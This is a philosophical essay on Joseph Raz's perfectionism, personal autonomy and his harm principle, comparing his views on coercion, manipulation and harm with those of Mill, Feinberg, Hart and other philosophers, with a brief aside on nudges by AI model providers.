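# Promoting the good without coercion, and whether AI nudges fit the harm principle

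## Perfectionism, neutrality and Raz's idea of autonomy

In political philosophy, perfectionism is the view that government may promote some ways of life because they are good and discourage others because they are bad or worthless. Its main rival is state neutrality, the view that government should not favour any contested idea of the good life. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022) defended a form of perfectionism in which government may encourage valuable pursuits by many means but may coerce people only to prevent harm.

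Suppose a government wants more people to make music. It could jail those who refuse to learn an instrument, subsidise lessons, advertise the pleasures of playing in a band, or enrol every adult in a weekly class and let anyone who objects opt out by ticking a box. Hardly anyone would defend the jail sentence. The other measures leave people free to spend the evening some other way, but they work differently. A subsidy lowers the price of lessons, an advertisement changes what people believe or want, and automatic enrolment works because most people never get round to opting out. An AI assistant cannot jail anyone, but the company that provides it can give music tuition away, have the assistant recommend the guitar whenever a user complains of boredom, or switch on a daily practice reminder that stays on until the user turns it off.

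### What perfectionists and neutralists disagree about

Political perfectionism grew out of theories of the good life. As Steven Wall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold that some activities, relationships and states are good in themselves, and not because anyone desires or enjoys them. Some follow Aristotle and ground these goods in human nature. On this view, reasoning well is good because the capacity to reason is essential to being human. Others list the goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and defend each one separately. It is a short step from there to the political claim that, if some lives are better than others, government should, other things being equal, prefer policies that help people live them. The most influential recent critics grant, at least for the sake of argument,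 that some lives are better, but deny that the state should concern itself with this.

On one version of neutrality, the state may not promote the good unless the people under its authority consent; on another, it may not aim to do so without a consensus in society. A third version, which owes much to John Rawls, holds that the state should not justify its actions by appeal to ideas of the good about which reasonable people disagree. This version does not require policies to affect everyone equally. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, John Stanton-Ife uses the example of a national park that benefits hikers but whose trees spoil television reception. The state stays neutral if it creates the park for clean air, but not if it does so to shake up lazy viewers. Similarly, a government could pay for music lessons to keep teenagers out of trouble,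 but not because a musical life is better than one in front of a screen. Some neutralists want more than neutral justification, since a state that promoted one religion purely to keep civil peace would meet that standard and still not seem very neutral.

Neutrality appeals to people mainly as a response to reasonable disagreement about how to live. Rawls pointed out that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different views on this, since the evidence is hard to weigh and the values are hard to rank. Because the state backs its decisions with force, neutralists think it owes each citizen a justification that does not start by rejecting that citizen's whole outlook. Many also doubt that officials can promote the good competently. Officials may hold false beliefs about it, and a government department set up to promote friendship would probably do friendship more harm than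 good.

Perfectionists argue that a state can favour a pursuit and still respect people. If it publicly gives its reasons, it treats them as capable of following an argument and revising their views. Raz also thought that strict neutrality would endanger much of what people cherish in their culture, because valuable ways of life often need political support to survive. Perfectionists do not have to believe in one best life either. Wall has proposed a restricted principle of neutrality for them, under which the state should be neutral between two ideals that people in the society actually hold when reason cannot rank them. A government that followed this principle could favour music over slot machines, but perhaps not over mountaineering.

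### Raz on autonomy

Raz set out the position in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Finnis counts it among Raz's influential early books in *Joseph Raz*, a memoir for the British Academy. The book's central value is personal autonomy, which for Raz means being part author of one's own life. A person is only part author because no one chooses their parents or when they are born. Penner's test for autonomy, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, is whether one can reasonably ask a person, "What have you made of your life?"

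The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes personal autonomy from moral autonomy and from freedom. Personal autonomy can appear in any part of a person's life, while moral autonomy concerns moral obligation. Freedom is the ability to act without constraint, but autonomy depends on whether the desires and values that move a person are their own. Raz's account covers both this inner side and much of the outer freedom to act, because it sets three conditions for living autonomously: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. As Penner notes, Raz also used "autonomy" for the achievement of an autonomous life. A person can meet all three conditions and still drift through life without achieving autonomy in this second sense.

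*The Morality of Freedom* uses two imagined lives to explain what an adequate range of options is. The Man in the Pit is trapped for life with enough food and no pain, but he can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later, whether to sleep, or whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her wit and strength, and she has no chance to think about anything else. Any wrong decision would get her eaten, so the animal in effect settles what she does. An adequate range therefore includes large decisions as well as small ones, and survival must not depend on most of them. The options must also be varied. Raz thought that someone choosing between a town flat and a suburban house has a real choice, but someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses on identical plots does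 not.

Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, uses the case of a man in a pit, whom nobody pushed, to show that bad luck alone can deprive someone of autonomy, so the absence of interference by other people is not enough for it. Having good options is not enough either. Stanton-Ife, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law, describes a willing slave who does valuable work and would choose the same work without a master's orders. However good the slave's options are, someone else is in command, and on Raz's view that rules out autonomy. Raz concluded that independence is a separate condition and that autonomy is "in part a social ideal", because it concerns how people stand towards one another as well as what each of them can do. It is harder to say what violates independence, especially in cases of manipulation.

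The account also commits Raz to pluralism about value. Choosing a life is worth something only if there are several lives worth choosing, and Raz thought there are a great many, no two of which one person could fully combine. Penner's examples are the life of contemplation and the life of action. No common scale ranks them, and someone who picks one has not made a mistake by giving up the other. Many such lives depend on social practices, since nobody can become an orchestral violinist where there are no orchestras. A perfectionist government can therefore help keep these practices going, as well as give advice. It need not save all of them, because a person can lose an option and still have plenty. Raz thought autonomy was necessary for a good life only in societies like modern Western ones, whose work, marriages and institutions assume that people choose for themselves.

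A neutralist might agree with much of this, but would find Raz's next claim harder to accept: "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." A person who freely devotes their life to something worthless is autonomous, but the autonomy does not make that life better. Concern for autonomy therefore gives government a reason to secure good options but no reason to protect bad ones. A person loses nothing that matters for autonomy when government removes a worthless option, provided enough good options remain and the method of removal does no damage itself.

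Philosophers sympathetic to Raz have objected to this. Enoch, in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), finds it too strong to claim that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, or that bad options make no difference to its value. Wall argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. If either is right, even mildly discouraging a bad pastime can diminish autonomy, and defenders of such discouragement would have to weigh that loss.

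### The harm principle in Mill and in Raz

A government with a duty to create good options and eliminate repugnant ones might soon start banning things. Raz sought to prevent this by limiting the means it may use. According to Stanton-Ife's *The Limits of Law*, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz saw no principled limit on the moral goals that law may pursue, but did see limits on how it may pursue them. Raz thought coercion needs special justification because it violates the autonomy of the person coerced.

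The English philosopher John Stuart Mill expressed this limit as a rule long before Raz. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that power can rightfully be exercised over someone in a civilised community, against that person's will, only "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers call this the harm principle. Raz's version takes "the prevention of harm to anyone (himself included)" to be "the only justifiable ground for coercive interference with a person".

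Mill ruled out forcing adults to do things for their own good, but Raz allowed it in some cases. He spoke of a "ready embrace of various paternalistic measures", meaning measures that replace a person's own judgment of their good with someone else's. The two also differ on what harm means. Mill never defined it, while Raz defined it widely enough to include anything that diminishes a person's prospects.

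Mill's principle applies to criminal penalties and also to what *On Liberty* calls the moral coercion of public opinion. It does not restrict advice, instruction or persuasion, so Mill would not have objected in principle to someone arguing for music lessons. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* is about an ambiguity in Mill's wording. He could mean that the state may interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful, or that it may also interfere with harmless conduct when doing so prevents some harm. The second reading allows the state to tax a blameless shopkeeper to pay for a police force, which is hard to justify on the first.

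Other writers have kept the name of the principle and changed its content. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who wrote four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law, added serious offence to others as a good reason for prohibition. H. L. A. Hart, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, thought that Mill had carried the protest against paternalism to lengths that now looked "fantastic", since people often know their own interests less well than Mill supposed. All of them reject legal moralism, the view that the immorality of an act is by itself a reason to punish it. Stanton-Ife compares the grounds on which each would let the state coerce:

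| | Harm to others | Offence to others | Harm to self | Immorality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feinberg | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hart | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Raz | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |

Some of the entries need qualification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, Raz's "no" on offence still allows coercion where offensive behaviour is also harmful, because the harm justifies it. Feinberg's "yes" on harm to others covers only wrongful harm, so a tennis player who loses a final has no complaint against the winner. His "no" on harm to self applies to forcing people against their real will. He called force that carries out what a person actually wants "soft" paternalism, and doubted that it was paternalism at all.

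The whole table is about coercion, so it doesn't cover subsidised lessons, advertisements or automatic enrolment if they coerce nobody. Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism, gives an intelligent subsidy for the arts as an example of promoting the good without any coercion. But taxes fund such subsidies, and people who refuse to pay their taxes can end up in prison. Raz called taxation coercive, so it is open to question whether subsidies are really free of coercion. Even if they are, Raz's independence condition also excludes manipulation, and a government or a company can manipulate people without threatening them. Raz's position therefore also needs an account of whether subsidised lessons, advertisements and automatic enrolment manipulate people or leave them to make up their own minds.

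## Coercion and what Raz's harm principle forbids

Raz's harm principle restricts only coercion, so how much it forbids depends on what counts as coercion. Few people dispute the clearest cases. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, such as shutting someone in a cell, from coercion that works through the victim's own decision, as when a robber demands "your money or your life". The criminal law uses both, since it threatens everyone with penalties and locks up some of the people who ignore the threat. But many ordinary dealings also involve threats. When a manager threatens to dismiss a clerk for being late once more, for example, many people would hesitate to call that coercion.

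### Raz's definition and Nozick's baselines

Raz judged whether a threat is coercive by the moral position of the person who gives in. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that, on Raz's view, a threat forces someone to act only if the situation justifies or excuses what they do. One excuse is protecting "personal needs", by which Raz meant whatever a person must have to continue the life they have or have set out on. Someone who threatens to break a pianist's fingers threatens a personal need, even though the pianist could later make a satisfactory life doing something else. Lesser threats can also coerce if they justify giving in. A commuter who hands over a phone to avoid a punch is acting sensibly, even though their career is not at stake.

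The American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article on coercion shaped most later work on the subject, began with the proposal rather than the response to it. He defined a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off than it if they agree. The baseline can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. These usually coincide, but Nozick described a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the owner is making a threat, because the slave would rather not be beaten at all.

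Nozick and Raz agree about the robber. The difference matters more for the law, because we may be unable to use a definition of coercion that already contains moral judgments to decide which laws are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* list Raz among the philosophers who use a moralised baseline. On the strictest view of this kind, one person coerces another only by proposing to violate somebody's rights. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, tests that view on a man who often drinks and drives but stops because a new law threatens a fair penalty. Nobody has a right to escape fair punishment for drunk driving, so on the strict view the law does not coerce him, although many people feel that it does.

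If Raz had held the strict view, his harm principle would be circular. To know whether a ban on gambling coerced anyone, we would first have to know whether the government was entitled to punish gamblers, which is what the principle is supposed to determine. On Burra's account of Raz, however, the moral judgment is about the person who gives in to the threat. The threat of prison is a good enough reason to stop gambling whether or not the government is entitled to make it. Just laws can therefore coerce people, and Raz readily accepted that they do.

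The definition also keeps coercion fairly narrow. Kiener describes an experiment in El Paso in which researchers put mirrors in shopping trolleys to make shoppers more aware of themselves and their weight as they bought food. The philosopher Caloia argues that the shame this causes some shoppers could amount to coercion. Raz would find it hard to agree, since nobody threatens the shoppers and a moment's embarrassment would rarely excuse what someone does. If using the mirrors wrongs anyone, it probably does so in some way other than coercion.

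### Why Raz limits the means and not the aims

Raz left government's aims open because he thought it made no sense to call something good and then deny that its goodness is a reason to do anything about it. If orchestras enrich people's lives, a minister has a reason to support them, and if slot machines waste people's lives, the minister has a reason to discourage them. Raz drew the limit at coercion because of what it does to people. In the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), he argued that perfectionism and the harm principle are compatible so long as perfectionists renounce coercion and concentrate on maintaining the conditions in which autonomy and a variety of good lives are possible.

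He gave two arguments that coercion is a special threat to autonomy. The independence argument runs as follows:

1. People live autonomously only if others do not coerce or manipulate them.
2. Coercion subjects one person's will to another's, so it breaks this condition however many good options the person still has.
3. Coercion also expresses domination and disrespect for the person coerced.
4. A government that values autonomy therefore has a reason not to coerce anyone, even when coercion would cost that person no valuable option.

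The side-effects argument concerns what people lose:

1. Criminal penalties take away many options at once.
2. There is no practical way to coerce people out of their repugnant options without interfering with their other choices.
3. Criminal penalties therefore deprive people of valuable options, which they need for autonomy.
4. A government that values autonomy therefore has a reason not to use criminal penalties, even against repugnant conduct.

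Neither argument so far involves harm. Raz introduced it by comparing the autonomy that coercion takes away with the autonomy it protects. Harm, in his sense, reduces autonomy, so a government that coerces people out of violence takes some autonomy away but protects more. But Raz thought that having repugnant options, and even freely pursuing them, doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy. A government that coerces people out of a harmless vice therefore reduces their autonomy without protecting any.

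Two examples support the claim that coercion does more than remove options. Burra compares a person who pays a gunman to stay alive with one who pays a surgeon for a life-saving operation. Both pay because they would otherwise die, but only the gunman created the danger in order to get the money. Garnett imagines a long-term prisoner who is terrified of life outside. During a riot, a fellow inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. She acted under coercion, even though she now has far more options than she had in jail.

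### The footballer and the smoker

Imprisonment fits the side-effects argument well. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the limits of law, Stanton-Ife draws on Richard Lippke's list of what prison does to people. It restricts their movement, makes them uncomfortable and idle, cuts them off from family and friends, takes away their privacy, and puts them under bureaucratic control that Lippke likens to the subservience of youth. Prison keeps a gambler out of the casino, but it also keeps them from their job, their Sunday football team and their children's birthdays.

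Most penalties are milder than this. Stanton-Ife's example is the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who had to wear an electronic tag as part of his sentence for drink-driving. He kept playing in the top English division, and a referee allowed him to wear the tag during a match as long as he padded it under his sock. Pennant was living what Stanton-Ife calls the dream of most English lads while serving a criminal sentence, and he plainly had an adequate range of valuable options.

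The smoker case from the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is more awkward for Raz. The philosopher Robert Adams thought it wrong to impose serious criminal penalties for using tobacco where the smoke bothers nobody else, but entirely appropriate to discourage smoking by taxing it. Stanton-Ife imagines a state that taxes tobacco heavily, then drops the tax and makes possession a crime. The fines are so low that even the most stubborn offender pays much less in a year than smokers used to pay in tax, and a conviction carries about as much stigma as a parking offence. Smokers are now criminals, but they have more money to spend on other things. If the only problem with coercion were that it reduces people's options, smokers would be better off with the fine than with the tax.

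Raz admitted that some forms of coercion are less severe than imprisonment, but he insisted that all of them, "at least in this world", invade autonomy in a fairly indiscriminate way. He has a point, since a fine takes money that a smoker could have spent on anything. But a tobacco tax does the same, and neither has to take enough to leave anyone short of good options. The words "at least in this world" also suggest that the problem is practical. A compulsory block on bank cards that stopped only payments to casinos would not be indiscriminate, and the side-effects argument would give little reason to object to it.

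Even where coercion does devastate a life, the harm principle does not follow. A government that sends someone to prison for ten years needs a very strong reason, but Stanton-Ife observes that the severity of the sentence does not show that the reason must be harm rather than serious wrongdoing. He considers shrinking the harm principle to a rule about imprisonment, with a separate duty to be careful about fines, electronic tags and community service. The side-effects argument could support such a rule, but it would be much narrower than the one Raz wanted, which applies to every coercive law.

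### The meaning of coercion

Raz used social convention to explain why coercion seems to treat a person as an object even when it does them very little harm. Coercion and manipulation tend to reduce people's options or distort the way they decide and form preferences. Because of this tendency, Raz thought, both have acquired a symbolic meaning, and they express disregard or even contempt "regardless of their actual consequences". Similarly, spitting at someone's feet does no damage, but everyone knows what it means. On this view, the tobacco fine can wrong smokers even if it leaves them richer, because the government is treating them as people who cannot be left to run their own lives.

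The convention has exceptions. Raz saw nothing wrong with using force to stop someone from stepping under a car, and he thought such cases confirmed that the meaning of coercion is conventional. Burra adds two qualifications from elsewhere in *The Morality of Freedom*. The symbolic importance of a choice can vary between cultures, as with the right to vote. Coercion also would not insult citizens if it came from an ideal liberal state, whose public morality is committed to protecting autonomy.

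These exceptions make the convention hard to apply. Hardly anyone would think it an insult to pull someone out of the road, but smoking also kills people, and the convention alone does not settle whether a small fine for smoking is an insult or more like that rescue. It is also unclear why a convention should have moral authority, since societies have had many bad ones.

Stanton-Ife's main worry is that such conventions may not single out coercion against harmless conduct. He compares Raz with the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen, who wants to replace the harm principle with a principle of dignity. Dan-Cohen reasons much as Raz does. He argues that slavery has come to stand for contempt because it usually brings suffering and disregard, and that it keeps this meaning even for an imaginary slave who is as well off and as free to choose as anyone else. He applies the idea to *State v Brown*,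 in which a man beat his wife when she drank. On the assumed facts, she had asked him to because she thought it the best cure for her severe alcoholism. Dan-Cohen thinks the court was right to convict the man. Since she had consented, and the beatings might even have done her good on balance, he concludes that the insult to her dignity justified the conviction. If social meaning can make an act insulting even when it harms nobody, the law may have a reason to forbid harmless insults. The form of argument Raz used to keep the law within the harm principle would then justify laws that go beyond it.

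Another problem is that the law also coerces thieves. If coercion expresses contempt simply by subjecting one person's will to another's, then laws against theft express contempt for thieves. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin denies that punishing immoral conduct has to be disrespectful, since it may show disrespect only for what the person did. Raz could reply that coercion is not an insult when it protects everyone's autonomy, as it does in his ideal liberal state. That seems reasonable for theft, but it means that whether a law is insulting depends on the reason for it rather than on the mere fact that it coerces.

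Burra's examples support the same point. "Come to work on time or I'll fire you" and "sleep with me or I'll fire you" threaten the same loss, but only the second is wrong. Raz might say that only the second expresses contempt. Burra suspects the better explanation is that a manager's power is for getting the job done. Similarly, whether threatening gamblers with prison insults them may depend on what the criminal law is for, which is what Raz and his conservative critics disagree about.

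Much now depends on Raz's claim that coercion against harmless vice restores no autonomy. Stanton-Ife also doubts this, and compares society to a tree that grows better after a tree surgeon removes a branch. If serious gambling is worthless and draws some people away from the families, jobs and hobbies they care about most, removing it might leave them more autonomous overall. Stanton-Ife suspects that a ban would do more harm than good, but this is a practical objection, not one of principle. Raz can reply that if gambling really ruins people's prospects, it is harmful in his wide sense, so the harm principle already allows coercion against it. This reply saves the principle but allows many laws that Mill would have rejected.

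### George's objection and the place of manipulation

The legal philosopher Robert George, in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991), concluded that Raz's perfectionism gives no principled reason to reject laws that use coercion to uphold public morality. These "morals laws" punish conduct because it is immoral, even if it has no victim. George thought conservative perfectionists and neutralist liberals were both right about this, though they draw opposite lessons from it.

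The objection is strong because it relies on Raz's own premises. Suppose a town bans an entertainment that is degrading but harmless. Since Raz valued autonomy only in pursuit of the good, the ban takes nothing from the would-be audience that he counts as valuable. If coercion is bad because it damages autonomy, it is hard to see what damage this ban does. The town may still have practical reasons not to impose it, since the police might enforce it unfairly or the councillors might be wrong about what is degrading. But a conservative can accept these reasons and still insist that a well-drafted morals law, enforced with care, would be legitimate.

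Christopher Wolfe, who takes up George's criticism in *Contemporary Liberalism and Autonomy II* (2009), reports that Raz argues in a later essay, "Liberty and Trust", that coercive moral paternalism subjects people to the will of others, denies them full citizenship and undermines the trust that citizens need. This is the most promising reply to George, because it does not depend on the value of the forbidden option. Like the willing slave, the would-be audience may lose nothing worthwhile, but they still live under officials who use threats to settle what is worth watching. The law against theft threatens thieves too, but it also protects their own belongings and plans, while people whose harmless pastime is forbidden get no such protection in return.

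Raz's reply is a good one, but his arguments support a strong presumption against criminalising harmless conduct, not an absolute bar on morals laws. How much a ban damages trust depends on the society. A minority with a long history of persecution has good reason to see a new ban as one more exclusion, while a trivial fine in a town where almost everyone shares the councillors' opinion might do little damage. And if independence is what justifies the presumption, harm may not be the right test for when the law may coerce. Arthur Ripstein, a critic of the harm principle, would let the law coerce people only when their conduct wrongfully interferes with the sovereignty of others, and Stanton-Ife wonders whether Raz's independence argument collapses into a principle of that kind.

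Relying on independence also creates a difficulty for perfectionists who prefer encouragement to prohibition, because Raz's passage on contempt names manipulation alongside coercion. Burra notes that someone can invade another person's autonomy by manipulation without removing any of their options. Garnett lists manipulation with physical force and threats as ways of subjecting a person to a foreign will, and he counts all three as coercion in the sense that makes a life go worse. Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion, so his harm principle does not rule out a manipulative advertisement for music lessons. But if manipulation expresses contempt whatever its consequences, the advertisement wrongs the people who fall for it, even if they later join a band they love.

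## Harm as loss of autonomy

Raz's harm principle allows coercion only to prevent harm, so its scope also depends on what counts as harm. If only injuries and thefts count, government may use coercion for little more than running the police and the courts. Raz thought people can also harm someone by failing to improve that person's situation when they have a duty to do so. He could therefore argue that a government can keep to the harm principle while it taxes people to pay for orchestras or makes parents send their children to school.

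### Three ideas of harm

The simplest definition of harming people is making them worse off than they were before. This works for a broken arm or a stolen purse, but in *Harm Principles* Edwards describes a case where it fails. A doctor maliciously gives a feverish patient a drug that prolongs the fever. The patient is no worse off than before taking the drug, so by this definition the doctor has done no harm.

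One remedy is to compare the patient's condition with what it would have been without the drug. The philosopher Collis Tahzib argues in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that this comparison fails in other cases. Suppose someone buys a coffee as a present for another person, but is tempted by the smell and drinks it. The other person is worse off than they would have been, but has hardly suffered harm. Or suppose an attacker breaks one of a victim's legs, when a second attacker would otherwise have broken both. The first attacker has obviously harmed the victim, even though the victim is better off than they would have been.

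Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, meaning one that violates their rights, so a tennis player who loses a final is set back but not harmed. He offered fifteen maxims, rather than a general theory of rights, for deciding which setbacks are wrongful. These exclude, for example, setbacks that people consent to, trivial setbacks, passing disappointments, and setbacks to "wicked or morbid" interests.

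Raz called it a "common misconception" that harming people always means leaving them worse off than they were. He thought we also harm a person by acts or omissions that leave him "worse off after them than he should then be". An executor who never hands over a legacy leaves the heir as rich as before, but most people would say the heir has suffered harm.

In another respect Raz's idea is quite narrow, because it concerns a person's prospects. As Edwards explains, people suffer harm in this sense when they lose opportunities or the ability to use them. A painful visit to the dentist or a joke in bad taste normally harms nobody, but jokes that drive someone out of a job do harm that person.

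### From autonomy to coercion

With this idea of harm, Raz could bring much of what a perfectionist government does within the harm principle. His argument in *The Morality of Freedom* runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an interest in living a valuable, autonomous life.
2. They can do so only if they have the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence.
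3. This interest is important enough to give others a duty to secure these conditions, which government carries out on their behalf.
4. Anyone who fails in a duty to a person harms that person, even if the duty was to improve their situation and the failure leaves them no worse off than before.
5. Failing to secure the conditions of autonomy therefore harms the people who lack them.
6. Coercion that makes people do their part in securing these conditions therefore prevents harm, and the harm principle allows it.

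A follower of Mill will probably object to step 4. They might say that the executor wrongs the heir, but that calling every breach of duty a harm only causes confusion. The definition matters because Mill's principle makes harm the test of when government may use force, so a wider meaning gives government more power.

Step 3 also needs defending. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall points out that a person's interest in having an option gives them a claim to it only if the interest is weighty enough to justify putting duties on others. For example, a child may have a real interest in learning the harpsichord even though the neighbours don't owe them one.

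### What the argument permits

If loss of autonomy counts as harm, the most obvious use of the harm principle is to justify taxes that fund cultural options. In the chapter *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), Raz argues that autonomy requires acceptable options, which in turn require collective goods, meaning goods that are valuable in themselves and benefit many people in a society. A musical culture is one example, since nobody can supply one to a single violinist. If people need such a culture to have an adequate range of options, those who refuse to help pay for it harm them. Raz says that breaking the duty to contribute harms "those it is meant to benefit", but it can be hard to identify these people, since many may never learn that they had a talent for music.

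Compulsory schooling is easier to defend, because it is clear who loses without it. Parents who teach a child nothing leave the child without abilities that an autonomous adult needs. The child is then worse off than he or she should be, though no worse off than before. School also restricts the child, but Raz allowed government to limit a person's autonomy now in order to increase it later.

The same reasoning extends to adults who endanger themselves. Fastening a seat belt is a moment's trouble for a driver and may preserve decades of choices. Wall similarly argues that we should generally put a person's autonomy over a whole life ahead of the best set of options at one time. He also describes "enticing" options, like the song of the Sirens, which people tend to take up whenever they can and may lead them away from their own plans. A compulsory pause between bets might help some gamblers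 stick to their plans.

Protecting people from themselves is a problem for Raz, however. He held that calling an act harmful implies that it is wrong unless something justifies it. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may not wrong anyone, unless people have duties to themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall accepts that people have such duties and reads Raz's principle as allowing government to enforce some of them. Feinberg would object that the motorcyclist has consented to the risk, and that autonomy is a sovereign right that others may not infringe even for the person's own good.

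A government can remove worthless options without arguing that this prevents harm, as long as it coerces nobody. A council that thinks slot machines are a waste of time can stop renting them space in its leisure centres and put in table tennis instead, provided the players still have enough good things to do. If the council also refuses a licence to a private arcade and threatens to fine the owner for opening anyway, it is coercing the owner, so it must show that this prevents harm and not only that the machines are worthless.

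### The taxpayer and the library

Suppose a town charges every household £40 a year for public libraries, and one resident, who never reads, refuses to pay. Would making this resident pay prevent harm?

If harm means being worse off than before, refusing to pay the £40 can be harmful only if the town already has a library. Readers would be worse off if their library closed for lack of money. But if the £40 would help open the town's first library, refusing to pay leaves everyone as they were. A government could therefore force people to pay to keep a library open but not to start one, which seems arbitrary.

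On Feinberg's account, the refusal harms readers only if it sets back their interests and violates their rights. Readers have an interest in the library, but it is much less clear that they have a right to the resident's £40. The resident may be taking unfair advantage of the households that pay, but even that assumes the town was entitled to impose the charge, and the fifteen maxims do not settle whether it was.

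On Raz's account, whether the residents are entitled to something like a library depends on their other options. In a poor town with no bookshop and little to do in the evenings, they may well lack an adequate range of options, and would then be entitled to something like a library whether or not the town has built one yet. In a town full of bookshops, theatres and evening classes, they might already have an adequate range, in which case the resident would not be breaking a duty to provide one.

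| Idea of harm | Does refusing to fund an existing library harm people? | Does refusing to fund a first library harm people? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off than before | Yes, if the library closes or gets worse | No |
| Feinberg's wrongful setback | Only if it violates their rights | Only if it violates their rights |
| Raz's failure of duty | Yes, if they would lack an adequate range without it | Yes, if they lack an adequate range without it |

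Raz and Feinberg both make harm depend on what people are entitled to, so their accounts of harm are closer than they first appear. But Raz argues that people are entitled to good options, while Feinberg leaves that question open.

One household's £40 will not decide whether a library survives, so it is hard to find anyone harmed by that household's refusal to pay. But the town has to choose a rule for everyone, and if all households could opt out, the library might well close. Raz's principle is about preventing harm, so it can allow a compulsory charge, much as it can allow a tax for the police.

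### The charge of emptiness

A minister could describe almost any gap in people's lives as a failure to give them their due, whether it is a town without an opera house, a shortage of chess clubs or too little time for friends. If every shortfall in valuable options is a harm, then nearly any tax or compulsory programme prevents harm, and the harm principle no longer restrains government.

Mill's version is open to a similar worry. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* observes that once harm includes more than bodily injury, it is difficult to limit the definition without being arbitrary or relying on highly disputable values. The legal philosopher Antony Duff has argued that defenders of the principle tend to stretch their idea of harm to cover whatever they already want to criminalise. If they always do this, the principle becomes circular and permits them to criminalise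 whatever they already think they may.

Duff had in mind cases like one from Arthur Ripstein, in which an intruder naps in a stranger's bed and leaves without anyone knowing. The intruder acted wrongly, but it is hard to see any harm. Edwards replies that we can forbid such trespasses without stretching the idea of harm. If harmless trespass were legal, more people would trespass, some of them would run into the owner, and nervous householders would spend money on locks. The law against trespass therefore prevents harm even when a particular trespass does none. This is a good answer to Duff, but it doesn't settle how much Raz's wider idea of harm includes.

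Raz had already conceded part of the charge. He thought the harm principle was merely formal and led to no conclusions about policy without a moral theory of what people owe one another. Tahzib infers that the principle is redundant, or nearly so, as an explanation of anybody's rights. On Raz's approach, we must show that people have a right to their beliefs, by appeal to autonomy or something similar, before we can call those beliefs harmless. Liberals often reverse this order when they say that people may believe what they like because beliefs harm no one else.

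Tahzib thinks the alternatives are worse. Definitions of harm that avoid morality give the wrong answer about the coffee and the broken leg. Ordinary intuition works for "broken bones and stolen purses", but people's intuitions differ about public drunkenness or refusing an easy rescue. Another philosopher, Anna Folland, replies that we rely on the word "harm" elsewhere without a perfect definition, such as when we say that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Tahzib answers that this claim is mainly about the difference between doing and allowing, while the harm principle is about harm. Feinberg's fifteen maxims do rely on morality, but it is unclear what they all have in common. That leaves definitions like Raz's, which take their content from a whole moral theory.

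But defenders of other theories can use Raz's argument too. In Tahzib's rewritten version, people have an interest in health, which gives government a duty to protect them from their own weakness of will. Breaking that duty would harm them, so the harm principle allows compulsory seat belts. A medieval inquisitor could similarly argue that people have an interest in eternal salvation, that government therefore has a duty to stamp out heresy, and that neglecting this duty would harm them. Tahzib rules out the inquisitor's argument by requiring the underlying theory to be minimally plausible or faithful to the motives behind the harm principle, but admits that these requirements are weak. A libertarian who thinks nobody owes anyone a library could meet them as easily as Raz, so the harm principle cannot settle whether the resident must pay the £40.

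Tahzib concludes that philosophers should consider dropping mid-level principles, which lie between general moral theories and particular cases, and arguing about the theories directly. Ben Bradley had already proposed letting the concept of harm "go the way of phlogiston", a substance chemists once thought burning things released. Tahzib would extend the proposal to exploitation and manipulation, among other concepts. One defence of such concepts is that they are a convenient label for what all serious theories condemn, such as killing. Tahzib replies that people mostly appeal to harm in disputes where the theories disagree. Another defence, which Tahzib considers promising but does not assess, compares these concepts to those of biology. Chemistry and physics may in principle explain everything living things do, but biology is still the best way to understand a frog.

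Even if Tahzib is right about explanation, a redundant principle can still restrain people. Income and prices, not a holiday budget, explain why a family can't afford Japan, but a family that keeps to its budget spends less. Similarly, a minister who accepts Raz's view that harm is a loss of autonomy cannot fine people merely because their hobby is worthless. In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law, Stanton-Ife makes the related point that although critics call harm a "black box" into which people can put anything they object to, Raz's account gives it definite content. How much the principle restrains people depends on that content.

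### Thresholds, proportionality and the cost of coercion

The duty Raz describes is to provide an adequate range of options, not every option that would make life better. Once people have enough options, another concert hall may be welcome, but its absence harms no one. This is the most direct reply to the charge of emptiness, and it requires a workable account of "enough".

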